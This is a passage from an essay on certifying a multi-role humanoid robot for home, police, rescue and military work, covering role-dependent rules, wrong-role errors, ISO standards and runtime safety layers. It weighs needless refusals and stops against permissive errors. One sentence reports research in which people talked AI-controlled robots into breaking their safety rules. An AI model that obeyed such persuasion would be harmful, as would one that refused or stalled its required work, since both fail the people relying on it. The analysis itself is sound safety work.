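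A designer cannot make a robot safe in every role by applying one role's rules to all of them, because no role has the strictest rules in every respect. The ICRC describes the police rules on force as more restrictive than the combat rules, but police forces around the world use tear gas and bullets that expand on impact, and treaties ban both as means of warfare. Longuet (2016), in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, defends the difference. On the estimates he cites, a lethal dose of CS, a common tear gas, is at least 2,500 times the dose that incapacitates, where the dose is the gas's concentration multiplied by the time a person breathes it. He argues that people are still more likely to absorb a lethal amount in battle, and that using the gas there can start an escalation to more toxic chemicals.

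Roles also differ in whose words a robot should act on. NFCC's *Performing rescues* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, advises rescuers to gather information from the public throughout an incident, including how many people are involved and where they were last seen. If a neighbour shouts that there is a child on the second floor, the robot should probably go there, even though the neighbour has no right to command it. However, HSE's *Heroism in the fire and rescue service*, a policy statement from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that a firefighter who independently takes a risk will usually endanger the rest of the team, though it accepts that firefighters in a fast-moving situation may sometimes have to act without specific orders or a safe procedure.

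Even orders from an authorized person have limits. Under United Nations guidance, obedience to a superior does not justify serious human rights violations by police officers. A patrol robot that always obeyed its assigned officer would therefore fall short of the standard for a human constable. A robot in any role should also take some statements into account no matter who makes them. For example, if anyone shouts that the robot is crushing their hand, it should check its grip.

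How much privacy people can expect depends on where the robot is and why they let it in. A home robot sees medicines, bank letters and people in their dressing gowns. Hangzhou's traffic robots send records of suspected offences to the police, and a home robot that did the same would be informing on the people who let it in. During a flood, most people would accept a rescue robot's camera in the bedroom if it might find them, but they would not expect the footage to be shown on the news.

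What counts as a safe failure also depends on the robot's job. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The machines discussed there included an underwater inspection robot that surfaces when it develops a fault, and a firefighting drone that flies back to its starting point or lands immediately if its battery runs critically low. Neither response would help a robot carrying a child down a flooded stairwell, which would need to reach a dry landing or hand the child over before it shut down. The workshop also identified difficulties with repurposing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits, which the city proposes to do three times.

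### Acceptable-action sets

Let *s* be a state, meaning everything the robot can sense at a given moment, and let *r* be its role. Write *A*ᵣ(*s*) for the set of actions that are acceptable in that state and role. A rule that ignores the role can be acceptable in all four only if the action it picks lies in the intersection of the four sets:

$$I(s) = A_{\text{home}}(s) \cap A_{\text{police}}(s) \cap A_{\text{rescue}}(s) \cap A_{\text{army}}(s)$$

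Suppose knee-deep water covers the ground floor of a block of flats and is still rising. The robot on the first floor knocks at a locked door and nobody answers. It can force the door, wait outside, or report the door by radio and move on.

In the rescue role, the robot has orders to check every flat before the stairs go under, and no human crew is close behind it. Someone may be lying unconscious inside, so it has to force the door. On patrol, it is guarding an evacuated building against theft. Silence is what it should expect, and no officer has authorised an entry, so it may wait or report. As a home help, it has come upstairs because a resident wants to know whether a neighbour is in, and again it may wait or report. In the army role, it is carrying radio batteries to soldiers on the roof, so it should report the door and keep climbing. The sets are then

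$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{home}}(s) &= A_{\text{police}}(s) = \{\text{wait},\ \text{report}\}\\
A_{\text{rescue}}(s) &= \{\text{force}\}\\
A_{\text{army}}(s) &= \{\text{report}\}
\end{aligned}$$

and their intersection is empty. However cautious its designer is, a robot that does not know its role has no option here that is right in all four. If a human crew were a minute behind, reporting would become acceptable in the rescue role as well, and the intersection would contain that one action. A robot limited to it would do no harm, but it would be little use to the rescue service, whose crew would still have to open every door.

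Each of the three options at this door is acceptable in at least one role, so a rule that permitted any action acceptable in some role would allow all three. Under that rule, the robot could break into evacuated homes while on patrol.

In May 1992, just after the Los Angeles riots, a group of soldiers and police officers drew up a table showing which of 15 kinds of mission soldiers could suitably carry out under each of three kinds of authority. These were state command, a federal order to restore law and order, and a federal order to preserve it. *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots* (Schnaubelt, 1997) reproduces the table. Only four missions appear under all three kinds of authority, and three of those, including guarding buildings, carry a qualification. Dispersing crowds and running traffic control points are missing from the list for preserving order. A soldier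 directing traffic would therefore have had to stop when the authority changed to preserving order, even if conditions at the crossroads stayed the same.

Treating the role as part of the state simplifies the notation to a single set *A*(*s*), but the robot still has to find out its role, and the locked door looks the same in all four roles. Research on semantic safety aims to improve robots' judgement about context, which would help if the robot could hear a groan or see a child's shoes in the hall, but would not enable it to determine whether an officer had authorised an entry.

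### Two kinds of wrong-role error

A false or missed order might leave a robot following the rules of the wrong role. The robot makes a permissive error if it does something those rules allow but its real role forbids, and a strict error if those rules stop it from doing something its real role requires. The same pair of roles can produce both errors. For example, a robot on police patrol that follows rescue rules might open a door that police rules forbid it to open, and might fail to follow a suspect because rescue rules don't allow it.

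Both kinds of error occurred among the troops in Los Angeles. California's governor had called out the state's National Guard, and the president then sent federal soldiers and Marines. Two police officers and some Marines went to a house where a couple were fighting. Someone inside fired birdshot through the door and hit the officers, and one of them shouted "cover me". To the police this meant aiming and being ready to shoot. The Marines had trained to respond to those words by firing, and they shot more than 200 bullets into the house. Children were inside, but nobody there was hurt. Schnaubelt takes the story from a book by James Delk, a National Guard general, who had some reason to make his troops look better than the Marines.

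Overly strict control led to refusals and delays. While the Guard was under state command, it approved virtually all police requests for help. Under federal command, it approved only about 20%, because the federal commander had decided that maintaining law and order was not one of his essential tasks. Many people blamed a law that restricts the use of troops as police, but Schnaubelt points out that the president's order had authorised the troops to restore law and order. Requests took six to eight hours on average, and even moving a squad across the street needed new approval. The refusals probably did little damage because the riots were largely over by then, but Schnaubelt argues that the same procedures could have made the troops much less useful at the start.

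Permissive errors are easier to trace to the robot than strict errors. Two hundred bullet holes have an obvious cause, and the family can sue. If a refused request leaves a shop unguarded, people blame the looters. If the city robot reports a locked door and moves on, the flood kills the person inside, and the robot's log shows that it followed its rules. Incident records will therefore tend to undercount strict errors, and a maker worried about lawsuits has a reason to prefer strict errors to permissive ones. Tests can also miss strict errors, because an engineer can watch for forbidden actions in any trial, but a strict error appears only if the trial includes someone who needs help.

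Needless stops can also affect the calculation of performance levels, which counts only dangerous failures. Suppose the robot's protective stop fails to work 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, a rate in the band for level e, and also triggers needlessly once every 100 hours. Most needless stops are a nuisance in a kitchen, but in a flood, continuing to move is itself a safety function, and a needless stop is a dangerous failure of it. If every needless stop put someone in danger, the rate of dangerous failures would be 10⁻² per hour, 100 times the upper limit for level a, the lowest grade. If only one in 100 did so, the rate would be right at that limit.

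Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. In Los Angeles, the federal commander ordered soldiers to keep their magazines in their pouches unless they faced a specific threat. Most Guard soldiers kept magazines in their rifles anyway. According to Schnaubelt, their officers tacitly accepted the risk of an accidental or unjustified shooting because they did not want a soldier to die while trying to load.

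### Human workers change roles too

It is reasonable to question whether a robot's change of role is a special danger, since human workers switch roles without being rebuilt or recertified each time. A nurse may serve as an army reservist at weekends, and National Guard soldiers fight wildfires as well as wars. The Marines in Los Angeles are a good test of this objection. About 1,500 went, many of them Gulf War veterans. Daly (2020), in *1992*, reports that they had no training in handling riots until a crash course the day before they entered the city. Chad Cole, then a 19-year-old lance corporal, told Daly that Marines can learn quickly because they respond to orders immediately. But the error at the house was an immediate response to what sounded like an order. Daly adds, again from Delk, that Army soldiers understood "cover me" as the police did, so even two branches of the same armed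 forces understood the phrase differently.

Practice seems to have been better preparation than a crash course. The officer who ran the Guard's operations cell had already approved hundreds of police requests for help with drug operations, and Schnaubelt credits that experience with making the early deployment smoother. The Fire Standards Board's *Operational Competence* (2025), a standard for fire services, adopts a definition of competence that requires people to perform "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". A robot may load the software for a new role in minutes, but it would not meet that definition until it had regularly done the job to the required standard.

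Experienced people also make both kinds of error within a single role. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, put 43 British fire commanders through two simulated emergencies. In one, five children had fallen down a sinkhole. Standard procedure was to wait for a specialist rope team, but national guidance allows commanders to depart from procedure to save life, to stop an incident escalating, or when inaction might lead others to put themselves in danger. A commander could, for example, send a firefighter down on equipment designed only for lowering. In the other, a fire was contained in a high-rise flat and threatened nobody, so commanders had no grounds for departing from the procedure of sending in two crews, one to fight the fire and one to protect the escape route.

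Only ten of the 43 commanders departed from procedure for the children, while 23 did so for the contained fire. They had an average of 16 years in command. They were volunteers in a simulation and might choose differently in a real emergency, but the results give reason to doubt that people reliably know when to depart from procedure. The sinkhole also caused the commanders more acute stress, which a robot would not experience.

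People have advantages that the city robot lacks. A constable who joins a flood rescue knows that her job has changed, and she has learned over her lifetime what a closed bedroom door means. She can notice when an order is ambiguous and ask about it. She can also refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish her if she obeys it. The workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe concluded that human-operated systems can often deal with trespassers better than autonomous robots can. Designers could build a robot that asks questions too, but they would have to show that it notices when it needs to ask.

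Human mistakes also tend to stay local. The Marines who misunderstood "cover me" were one small group at one house, and other troops could learn from their mistake. If the city bought 15 robots with the same software, all 15 could misunderstand the phrase in the same way on the same night.

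## The case for approving each use separately

Technical standards handle the differences between roles by treating a machine as safe only for a stated use in a stated place, so nobody has to show that it is safe in general. On this view, the city robot needs a separate approval for each of its four roles, and the city needs a new approval whenever it changes what the robot does or where it works.

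### Why engineers start from the use

Engineers can't list a robot's hazards until they know what it will be doing. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ties the number and types of hazards directly to the robot's application. It adds that the risks vary with the robot's purpose and with how people install, program and maintain it. For the city robot's battery, the main worry in a kitchen is a fire during charging. In a flood, water could reach the terminals while the robot is holding on to someone. On a supply road, a bullet could go through the casing, a hazard that an engineer would not think to test for with only the battery's data sheet and no stated use.

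ISO's machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards give general principles, such as how to assess a risk. Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety across many machines, as ISO 13849-1 does for control systems. Type C standards deal with one kind of machine, and designers follow them where they differ from type A or type B standards.

ISO has also moved towards more specific rules as it has gained experience. It published its first standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014, when few people had seen such robots in use. *Robotics*, ISO's proposal to revise the standard, acknowledges that the first edition paid too little attention to the hazards of each type of robot, and says the revision will set separate requirements for each type.

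Separate approval also helps to settle who is responsible. If a strap slips while the robot is carrying a casualty, investigators will want to know who decided that it was fit to carry people, and an approval for flood rescue would record that. Standards already divide safety duties between companies. ISO 10218 has one part for the manufacturer of an industrial arm and another for the firm that builds it into a working cell. In September 2026 the American trade association A3 completed a series on industrial mobile robots with a standard on the duties of the companies that use them, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

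Approving each use separately only works if someone accepts responsibility for each use. A maker can define a product's intended use so narrowly that nobody is responsible for what buyers actually do with it. Google DeepMind comes close to this by banning safety-critical uses of its planner.

### What the standards cover

ISO standards are voluntary, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, argues in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that companies still follow them because customers and regulators demand certificates. Four standards matter most for a humanoid.

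| Standard | Machines | State in mid-2026 | Main gap for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial arms | New edition since 2025 | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023 edition in force | Robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | 2014 edition in force, revision awaiting approval | Industrial, medical, military and police work |
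| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft | Everywhere outside industry |

ISO 10218 is the most mature of the four. Its new edition took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It adds cybersecurity requirements and new classes of robot with their own test methods, and now includes the rules for arms that share a workspace with people. However, a humanoid that walks between workstations would face hazards that ISO 10218 doesn't address. This is one reason ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* proposed a new standard.

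The revision of ISO 13482 has been slow. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The 2024 text has clauses on stability, autonomous decisions, operating modes and unauthorised use, all of which would matter for the city robot. But it excludes "military or public force application robots" and sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic or transporting people.

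ISO 25785-1 will be the first ISO safety standard for industrial robots that may fall over when they lose power. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee defined the standard's scope by balance instead. The draft also covers four-legged robots and balancing wheeled robots. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish in about May 2028, a 36-month schedule that Franklin considers fast.

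By June 2026 the text was a committee draft out for consultation, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The next version will need support from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026), and a final draft must then pass a confirmation vote.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. Even there, it does not cover hazards from extreme climates and other severe conditions, corrosive or potentially explosive atmospheres, underground work, nuclear sites, or dangerous loads such as molten metal. It would therefore be of little help with work inside a damaged nuclear plant, the job that inspired the DARPA Robotics Challenge. It also excludes robots if only an operator controls their speed and direction. The draft would therefore cover a humanoid that sometimes walks autonomously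 but not one that a remote operator always steers, even though the second could fall on someone just as easily.

China has a larger programme. In February 2026 a technical committee under its industry ministry announced a national system of humanoid standards in six parts, including one on applications and one on safety and ethics, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that the ministry published a draft guideline in August. The draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for grading what a robot can do and a system of unique identifiers. Identifiers could make separate approval easier to enforce, because an inspector could look up what each robot has permission to do. However, the application requirements that Xinhua describes are for industrial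 sites, and Hangzhou's police put humanoids on the street months before the ministry published its draft.

### Which of the city robot's roles have a standard

Home help is the only role with a standard written for it. ISO 13482 covers service robots that touch people, so it would apply when the robot steadies a resident on the stairs. But the revised text has no requirements for carrying her down if she faints.

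The draft of ISO 13482 only partly fits flood rescue. It does not exclude rescue by name, and a fire brigade could plausibly call its machine a professional service robot. But the draft excludes water-borne robots and doesn't address transporting people, so it offers little help with the two hardest parts of the job. ISO 25785-1 doesn't help with these either, because it is for closed workplaces and a flooded street is not one.

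Whether the draft standard covers police patrol robots depends partly on whether one reads it in English or German. In English, the exclusion for "public force" might mean only robots that use force, so the standard would still cover an unarmed patrol robot. The German wording in ISO's *Robotics* (2024) refers to robots for exercising public authority, which would probably exclude a robot that helps officers on patrol, even if it never touches anyone.

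Army supply falls outside all of these standards. ISO 13482 excludes military robots, and the draft of ISO 25785-1 gives them as an example of non-industrial use. Even ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, leaves out defence, though its exclusions don't mention the police. Armies have their own methods, such as the US military's MIL-STD-882E. It sets out how to find and rank the hazards of any system, but gives no specific limits for a humanoid that might fall on a soldier.

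The draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses as long as one of them is in scope. The city robot would have to meet the standard because of its housework. Since the certificate would describe the same machine that goes on patrol, a police chief could easily assume that it covered both jobs.

### Certification by context and capability

A study group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, looked for ways to close these gaps in 2025. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the group's findings on classification, stability and interaction. Like the ISO committee, the group decided not to define a humanoid. It recommends classifying all robots by their physical capabilities, behaviour and application.

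Most of the group's example scales run from 0 to 4. The city robot would score 4 for handling objects, because its two arms can reach into the same space. For movement it would score 3, since it balances by stepping, or 4 if it can also grip a handrail. It would score 4 for physical interaction with people because it has hands. These scores stay the same when the robot goes from housework to patrol. Only its application and, to some extent, its behaviour change, so a classification based on the body alone would put all four roles in one class.

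On stability, the group wants performance measures and safety tests for robots that balance actively, and regards this as the main barrier to wider use. Most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stays upright without power. The average humanoid in the group's data weighs 66 kg, and Prather and Keller warn that a falling one could trap a toddler or an elderly person. On interaction, the group asks for guidance on psychological effects as well as physical contact, because a human appearance encourages people to trust a robot more than its abilities justify.

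The group also compared nine uses. It rated general home help as a moderate risk and put security work in public places among the uses with the highest barriers, partly because of crowds, surveillance and hacking. This supports separate approval, because a robot good enough for home help might fall well short of what security work requires. The nine uses did not include rescue or military work.

Researchers have not given standards much attention either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. Standards, cybersecurity and social effects came up less often.

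Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, want governments to go further and make testing and certification mandatory for embodied AI, their term for AI systems that sense and act in the physical world. They propose certifying these systems by context and capability, and cite *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Adding capability is sensible because two home robots may share an intended use, but one that can lift 90 kg can injure people in ways that one limited to 5 kg can't. However, Perlo and colleagues deal mainly with civilian uses and say that military and police robots deserve separate consideration, so their proposal, like ISO's standards, doesn't cover those two roles.

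Their paper also describes research in which people persuaded AI-controlled robots to break their safety rules and carry out harmful tasks, which is evidence of a problem for any approval tied to a use. A factory arm is bolted in place, but the city robot can walk out of the kitchen it was approved for, and its model will attempt whatever someone prompts it to do. A robot approved for home help would need some mechanism that kept it to home help.

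### Counting the combinations

The most common-sense objection to separate approval is that there are too many uses. If a robot works in *R* roles, with *P* kinds of place in each, *A* attachments and *V* software versions a year, the number of approvals it needs each year is

$$N = R \times P \times A \times V$$

Suppose that the city robot has four roles and works in five kinds of place in each. It can carry three attachments, namely its ordinary hands, a winch and a cargo frame, and its maker releases new software every month. Then

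$$N = 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 12 = 720$$

If each approval takes two weeks of testing, one team can complete about 25 a year, and the city would need 29 teams for a single model of robot. Many of the combinations are unnecessary, such as a winch on a kitchen robot. Removing two-thirds of them would still leave 240 approvals a year, which would take about ten teams. A single team would need more than nine years to test one year's software, and the maker would release over 100 more versions in that time.

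These inputs are invented, and a robot with two releases a year would need far fewer approvals. But the factors multiply, so each new attachment or role adds a batch of tests to every release. Software is also harder to limit than the other three factors. A city can stop buying attachments, but it can't safely refuse every update, because some fix security flaws.

### Grouping uses into classes

Defenders of separate approval can reply that nobody needs to test every combination. Aviation regulators sort aeroplanes into categories and write requirements for each. In the United States and the European Union, the rules for small aeroplanes have four levels, for up to 1, 6, 9 and 19 passengers. A designer meets the requirements for the aeroplane's level and doesn't need a new approval for every airport.

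American rules allow one aircraft to hold certificates for both ordinary flying and special work such as crop spraying, if it meets the requirements in each configuration and its owner can convert it by simple mechanical means. A mechanic or official normally has to inspect it before it carries paying passengers again. A city could treat its winch in much the same way.

Grouping would sharply reduce the number of approvals. Suppose engineers can sort the city robot's sensible combinations into six classes and test one demanding case in each. The table also shows the effect if only two of the year's twelve releases were significant enough to need new tests.

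| Rule | Approvals a year | Test teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, every release | 720 | 29 |
| Sensible combinations, every release | 240 | 10 |
| Six classes, every release | 72 | 3 |
| Six classes, two releases | 12 | Half of one |

At 12 approvals a year the scheme is manageable, so the number of approvals isn't by itself enough reason to reject separate approval. But this reply depends on two assumptions that are much more likely to hold for aeroplanes than for robots: that a test of one case covers the rest of its class, and that most releases don't need new tests.

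A class is only useful if its members are alike in the ways that affect safety. An aeroplane's weight, speed and number of passengers are a good guide to how bad a crash would be, and regulators can check their categories against decades of accident records. Nobody has comparable records for humanoids. Two kitchens might belong to the same class by size, floor and number of people, yet a neural network might work well in one and misread a glass door in the other. Engineers can test a robot's mechanics with the heaviest load or the steepest stairs, but they don't know in advance which kitchen will be hardest for its neural network.

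The saving on software is doubtful for a similar reason. A maker can often show that a change to the battery display has no effect on how the robot moves, but it can't easily show the same for a retrained model. If the maker retrains the model for every release, the number of approvals goes back up to 72. Freezing the model between approvals seems to be the most practical answer, but buyers would then wait longer for improvements, including safety improvements.

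Aircraft categories are also designed for aircraft with a pilot. The certificate covers the machine, and the pilot's licence covers the judgement of the person flying it, who can refuse to take off in bad weather. If the city robot decides for itself whether to force a door, its approval has to cover that judgement too. The right choice depends on the robot's role, as with the locked door in the flood, so a class based only on physical conditions would be too broad. Engineers would have to split it by role, and each split would bring the number of approvals closer to one for each use.

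Finally, the city might hold valid approvals for home help and police patrol without anyone having tested the change from one to the other.

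## The case for one safety layer under every role

Approving each use separately becomes expensive largely because every software release can require new tests. A safety layer might avoid this. If it kept the robot within physical limits whatever the main model commanded, engineers could certify the layer once and treat the model as untrusted. The maker could then retrain the model every month without repeating the safety tests. In the best case, the city robot would need three approvals, one for each attachment, instead of the 720 a year required to test every combination.

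The physical argument for this view is strong. A grip that can break a person's wrist during housework can also break one during a flood rescue, so it seems that every role could share the same limits on speed, force and balance.

*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) proposed an early version of such a layer for personal robots, called a Safety Protection System. Designers break the robot's job into tasks, list the hazards of each and write rules against the serious ones. Those rules then run on the robot and block any command that violates them. In tests on a simulated mobile robot that moved objects, the system consistently caught faults the team planted in the controller. But the rules came from an analysis of the robot's tasks, so a new role would probably need a new analysis.

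### Handing control to a simpler controller

Many designs for such a layer use the Simplex architecture, which engineers have applied to aircraft electronics and robots. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, with a safe controller, which performs worse but which engineers can certify in advance. A decision module switches between them. In the city robot, the vision-language-action model would be the advanced controller. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, describe the sequence:

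1. The advanced controller runs the robot while the decision module checks the state of the robot and its surroundings at fixed intervals.
2. At each check, the module calculates whether the robot could break a safety rule before the next one.
3. If it could, the module hands control to the safe controller.
4. The safe controller brings the robot well inside the safe region, and the module then hands control back.

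Earlier Simplex systems had no principled way to take the last step. Desai and colleagues developed SOTER, a programming framework for robots, partly to provide one.

The module has to switch early enough for the safe controller to act. Suppose the city robot walks towards a staircase at 1 metre per second, the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the safe controller needs 0.5 metres to stop. The robot can cover another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the module must switch while the edge is at least 0.6 metres away.

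Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a surveillance drone. A widely used autopilot overshot at high speed and flew the drone into obstacles. The team then put separate modules around the route planner, the flight controller and the battery management. They report that this kept the drone safe in simulation and on real hardware, even after they planted bugs in the advanced controller. Their proof assumes accurate readings of the drone's position and condition, and the case study had no wind and only fixed, mapped obstacles. None of these conditions holds on a flooded street. A humanoid also needs a safe controller that keeps it on its feet, which is much harder to certify than one that lands a drone when its battery is low.

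### Keeping the robot inside a safe set

Simplex replaces the model's commands altogether when danger is near. A control barrier function lets the layer change them only as much as necessary. The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The layer then accepts a command *u* only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

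where the dot means the rate of change and α is a positive constant. When *h* is large, the robot may use up its margin quickly. As *h* shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks with it, and at the boundary, where *h* is zero, the margin may not shrink at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the inequality therefore stays there. If the model's command breaks the inequality, the layer calculates the closest command that satisfies it.

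Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them, then *h* = *d* − 0.5 and the inequality limits the robot's approach speed to α(*d* − 0.5). If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. If the model outputs an approach speed of 1.2 metres per second at both distances, the layer changes only the command at 1 metre. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, then at 1 metre the robot has to back away at 1.1 metres per second, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

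The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the corrected command and the sensors measure distance correctly. Recent filters for humanoids still need a lot of help. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one that gets obstacle positions from a separate headset and another that needs the shape of the surroundings in advance. The paper's own filter uses a depth camera on the robot, which a person steers remotely. The operator also marks the object the robot is supposed to touch, because the filter would otherwise treat it as an obstacle. A filter that kept the robot half a metre from everyone would likewise prevent it from steadying a resident on the stairs, so the layer needs some information about the job.

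### How hard the robot may hit someone

When the job requires contact, the layer has to limit the force instead. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share space with people, sets maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how to derive a speed limit from a force limit.

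They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass *m*_R, the part of the body that it hits has an effective mass *m*_H, and the spring is the person's soft tissue, with stiffness *k*. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses are moving at the same speed, and the kinetic energy lost since the impact is in the tissue. A spring under force *F* holds *F*²/2*k* of energy. Setting the two energies equal at the maximum permitted force gives

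$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v_{\max}^2=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. It estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass, plus its payload. By this rough rule, meant for industrial robots, the whole 80 kg city robot counts as 40 kg. If the forearm can swing away, the square root containing the masses is √(1/40 + 1/2), or 0.72. If a worktop pins the forearm, the term 1/*m*_H drops to zero and the square root falls to 0.16, which reduces the permitted speed to 22% of its value for a free forearm.

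ISO/TS 15066 deals with pinning more simply. It allows at least twice as much force in an impact of under half a second as in sustained contact, but leaves the masses unchanged. Zanella and colleagues consider their formula more appropriate for pinned limbs. A safety layer can measure the robot's speed, but it may have no way to detect a worktop behind someone's arm. The cautious solution is to assume there always is one and accept a much slower robot.

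The permitted speed also depends on what the robot is holding. Where pressure sets the limit, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 bans sharp shapes on the robot's surface, but this helps little when a home robot picks up a kitchen knife.

Another weakness is that the limits come from tests on healthy adults. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured how much pressure caused pain at 29 places on the body in 100 volunteers. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, repeated the test with 40 healthy men in their twenties, partly because they considered the existing limits too restrictive for efficient work. Neither group included children or people in poor health, whom a home robot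 would have to protect.

ISO carried the force and pressure limits unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists law-enforcement, military and household robots among the new edition's exclusions, along with equipment for lifting people. The collision formula works in any role, but the standard supports these limits only in industry. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. This makes it harder to certify a robot's limits once and use them in every role.

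### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

All these methods assume that the robot has a trustworthy way to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) examines how far factory safety methods can provide one for a humanoid. The team works at Siemens, which makes much of the equipment involved. They put a Unitree G1 in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell, where it carried a one-inch cube between two workstations. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

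Their safety chain has three stages. The detection stage consists of the light curtain, an emergency-stop button and the input module that reads them. In the evaluation stage, a fail-safe controller, which is an industrial computer designed for safety functions, determines whether the robot needs to stop. In the reaction stage, a wireless message goes to the robot's onboard software, which makes the walking controller bring the robot to a balanced halt. A person must then acknowledge the stop before the robot can move again.

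For comparison, the team used the published failure rates of a Siemens emergency-stop design for ordinary machines. In that design, the reaction stage is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power.

| Stage | Dangerous failures per hour in the reference design | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified parts, rate not yet calculated |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified parts, rate not yet calculated |
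| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors) | Balancing software, no known rate |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |

The reference total equals one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running, which is better than performance level e requires. Engineers could calculate the first two rates for the humanoid cell by the usual methods, but not the third, because nobody has established how often the G1's balancing software fails.

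The stages' failure rates add up, so one weak stage is enough to make the total too high. If, for illustration, the robot's reaction failed dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the total would be about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only level a. The detection and evaluation stages would contribute about 0.06% of that total, so improving them further would barely reduce it.

Contactors would not solve the problem, because a walking robot needs power to stay upright. If they cut the power in mid-step, the joints stop supporting the body and the robot falls. Unlike ordinary machines, a humanoid isn't safe when it is passive, which Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive gap. Stopping too abruptly can also make it fall. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first. Even after stopping, it needs working sensors,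 motors and software to remain standing, whereas an unpowered factory arm stays where it is.

The team did show that the G1 could stop safely when it lost contact with the controller. They cut communication in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired link and stopping the fail-safe controller. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are far too few to establish a failure rate like those in the table. The team left the frequency of needless stops and the stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

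Better onboard hardware could close part of the gap. The G1 has an ordinary commercial computer, so even the software that receives the stop message has no safety rating. Ding and colleagues plan to work towards a safety-rated computer on the robot itself, which could receive stop orders and detect lost messages much more dependably. Siemens claims that its fail-safe controller, including the safety messaging, has 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Even if that rate held on a walking robot, it would not cover the balancing software that has to carry out the stop order.

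### How much room a stop needs

As with the factory arm, the slower the stop, the farther away the light curtain has to be. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

$$S = K \times T + C$$

*K* is the speed at which people approach, set at 1.6 metres per second for walking. *T* is the total time from detection to standstill. *C* allows for how far part of the body can get through the curtain before the curtain reacts, and would be about 0.13 metres for a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide. Ding and colleagues break *T* down as follows.

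| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects someone | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 |
| Fail-safe controller completes a cycle | 15 to 40 |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39, with a limit of 192 |
| Robot's software handles the message | 5 to 20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300 to 1,000 |

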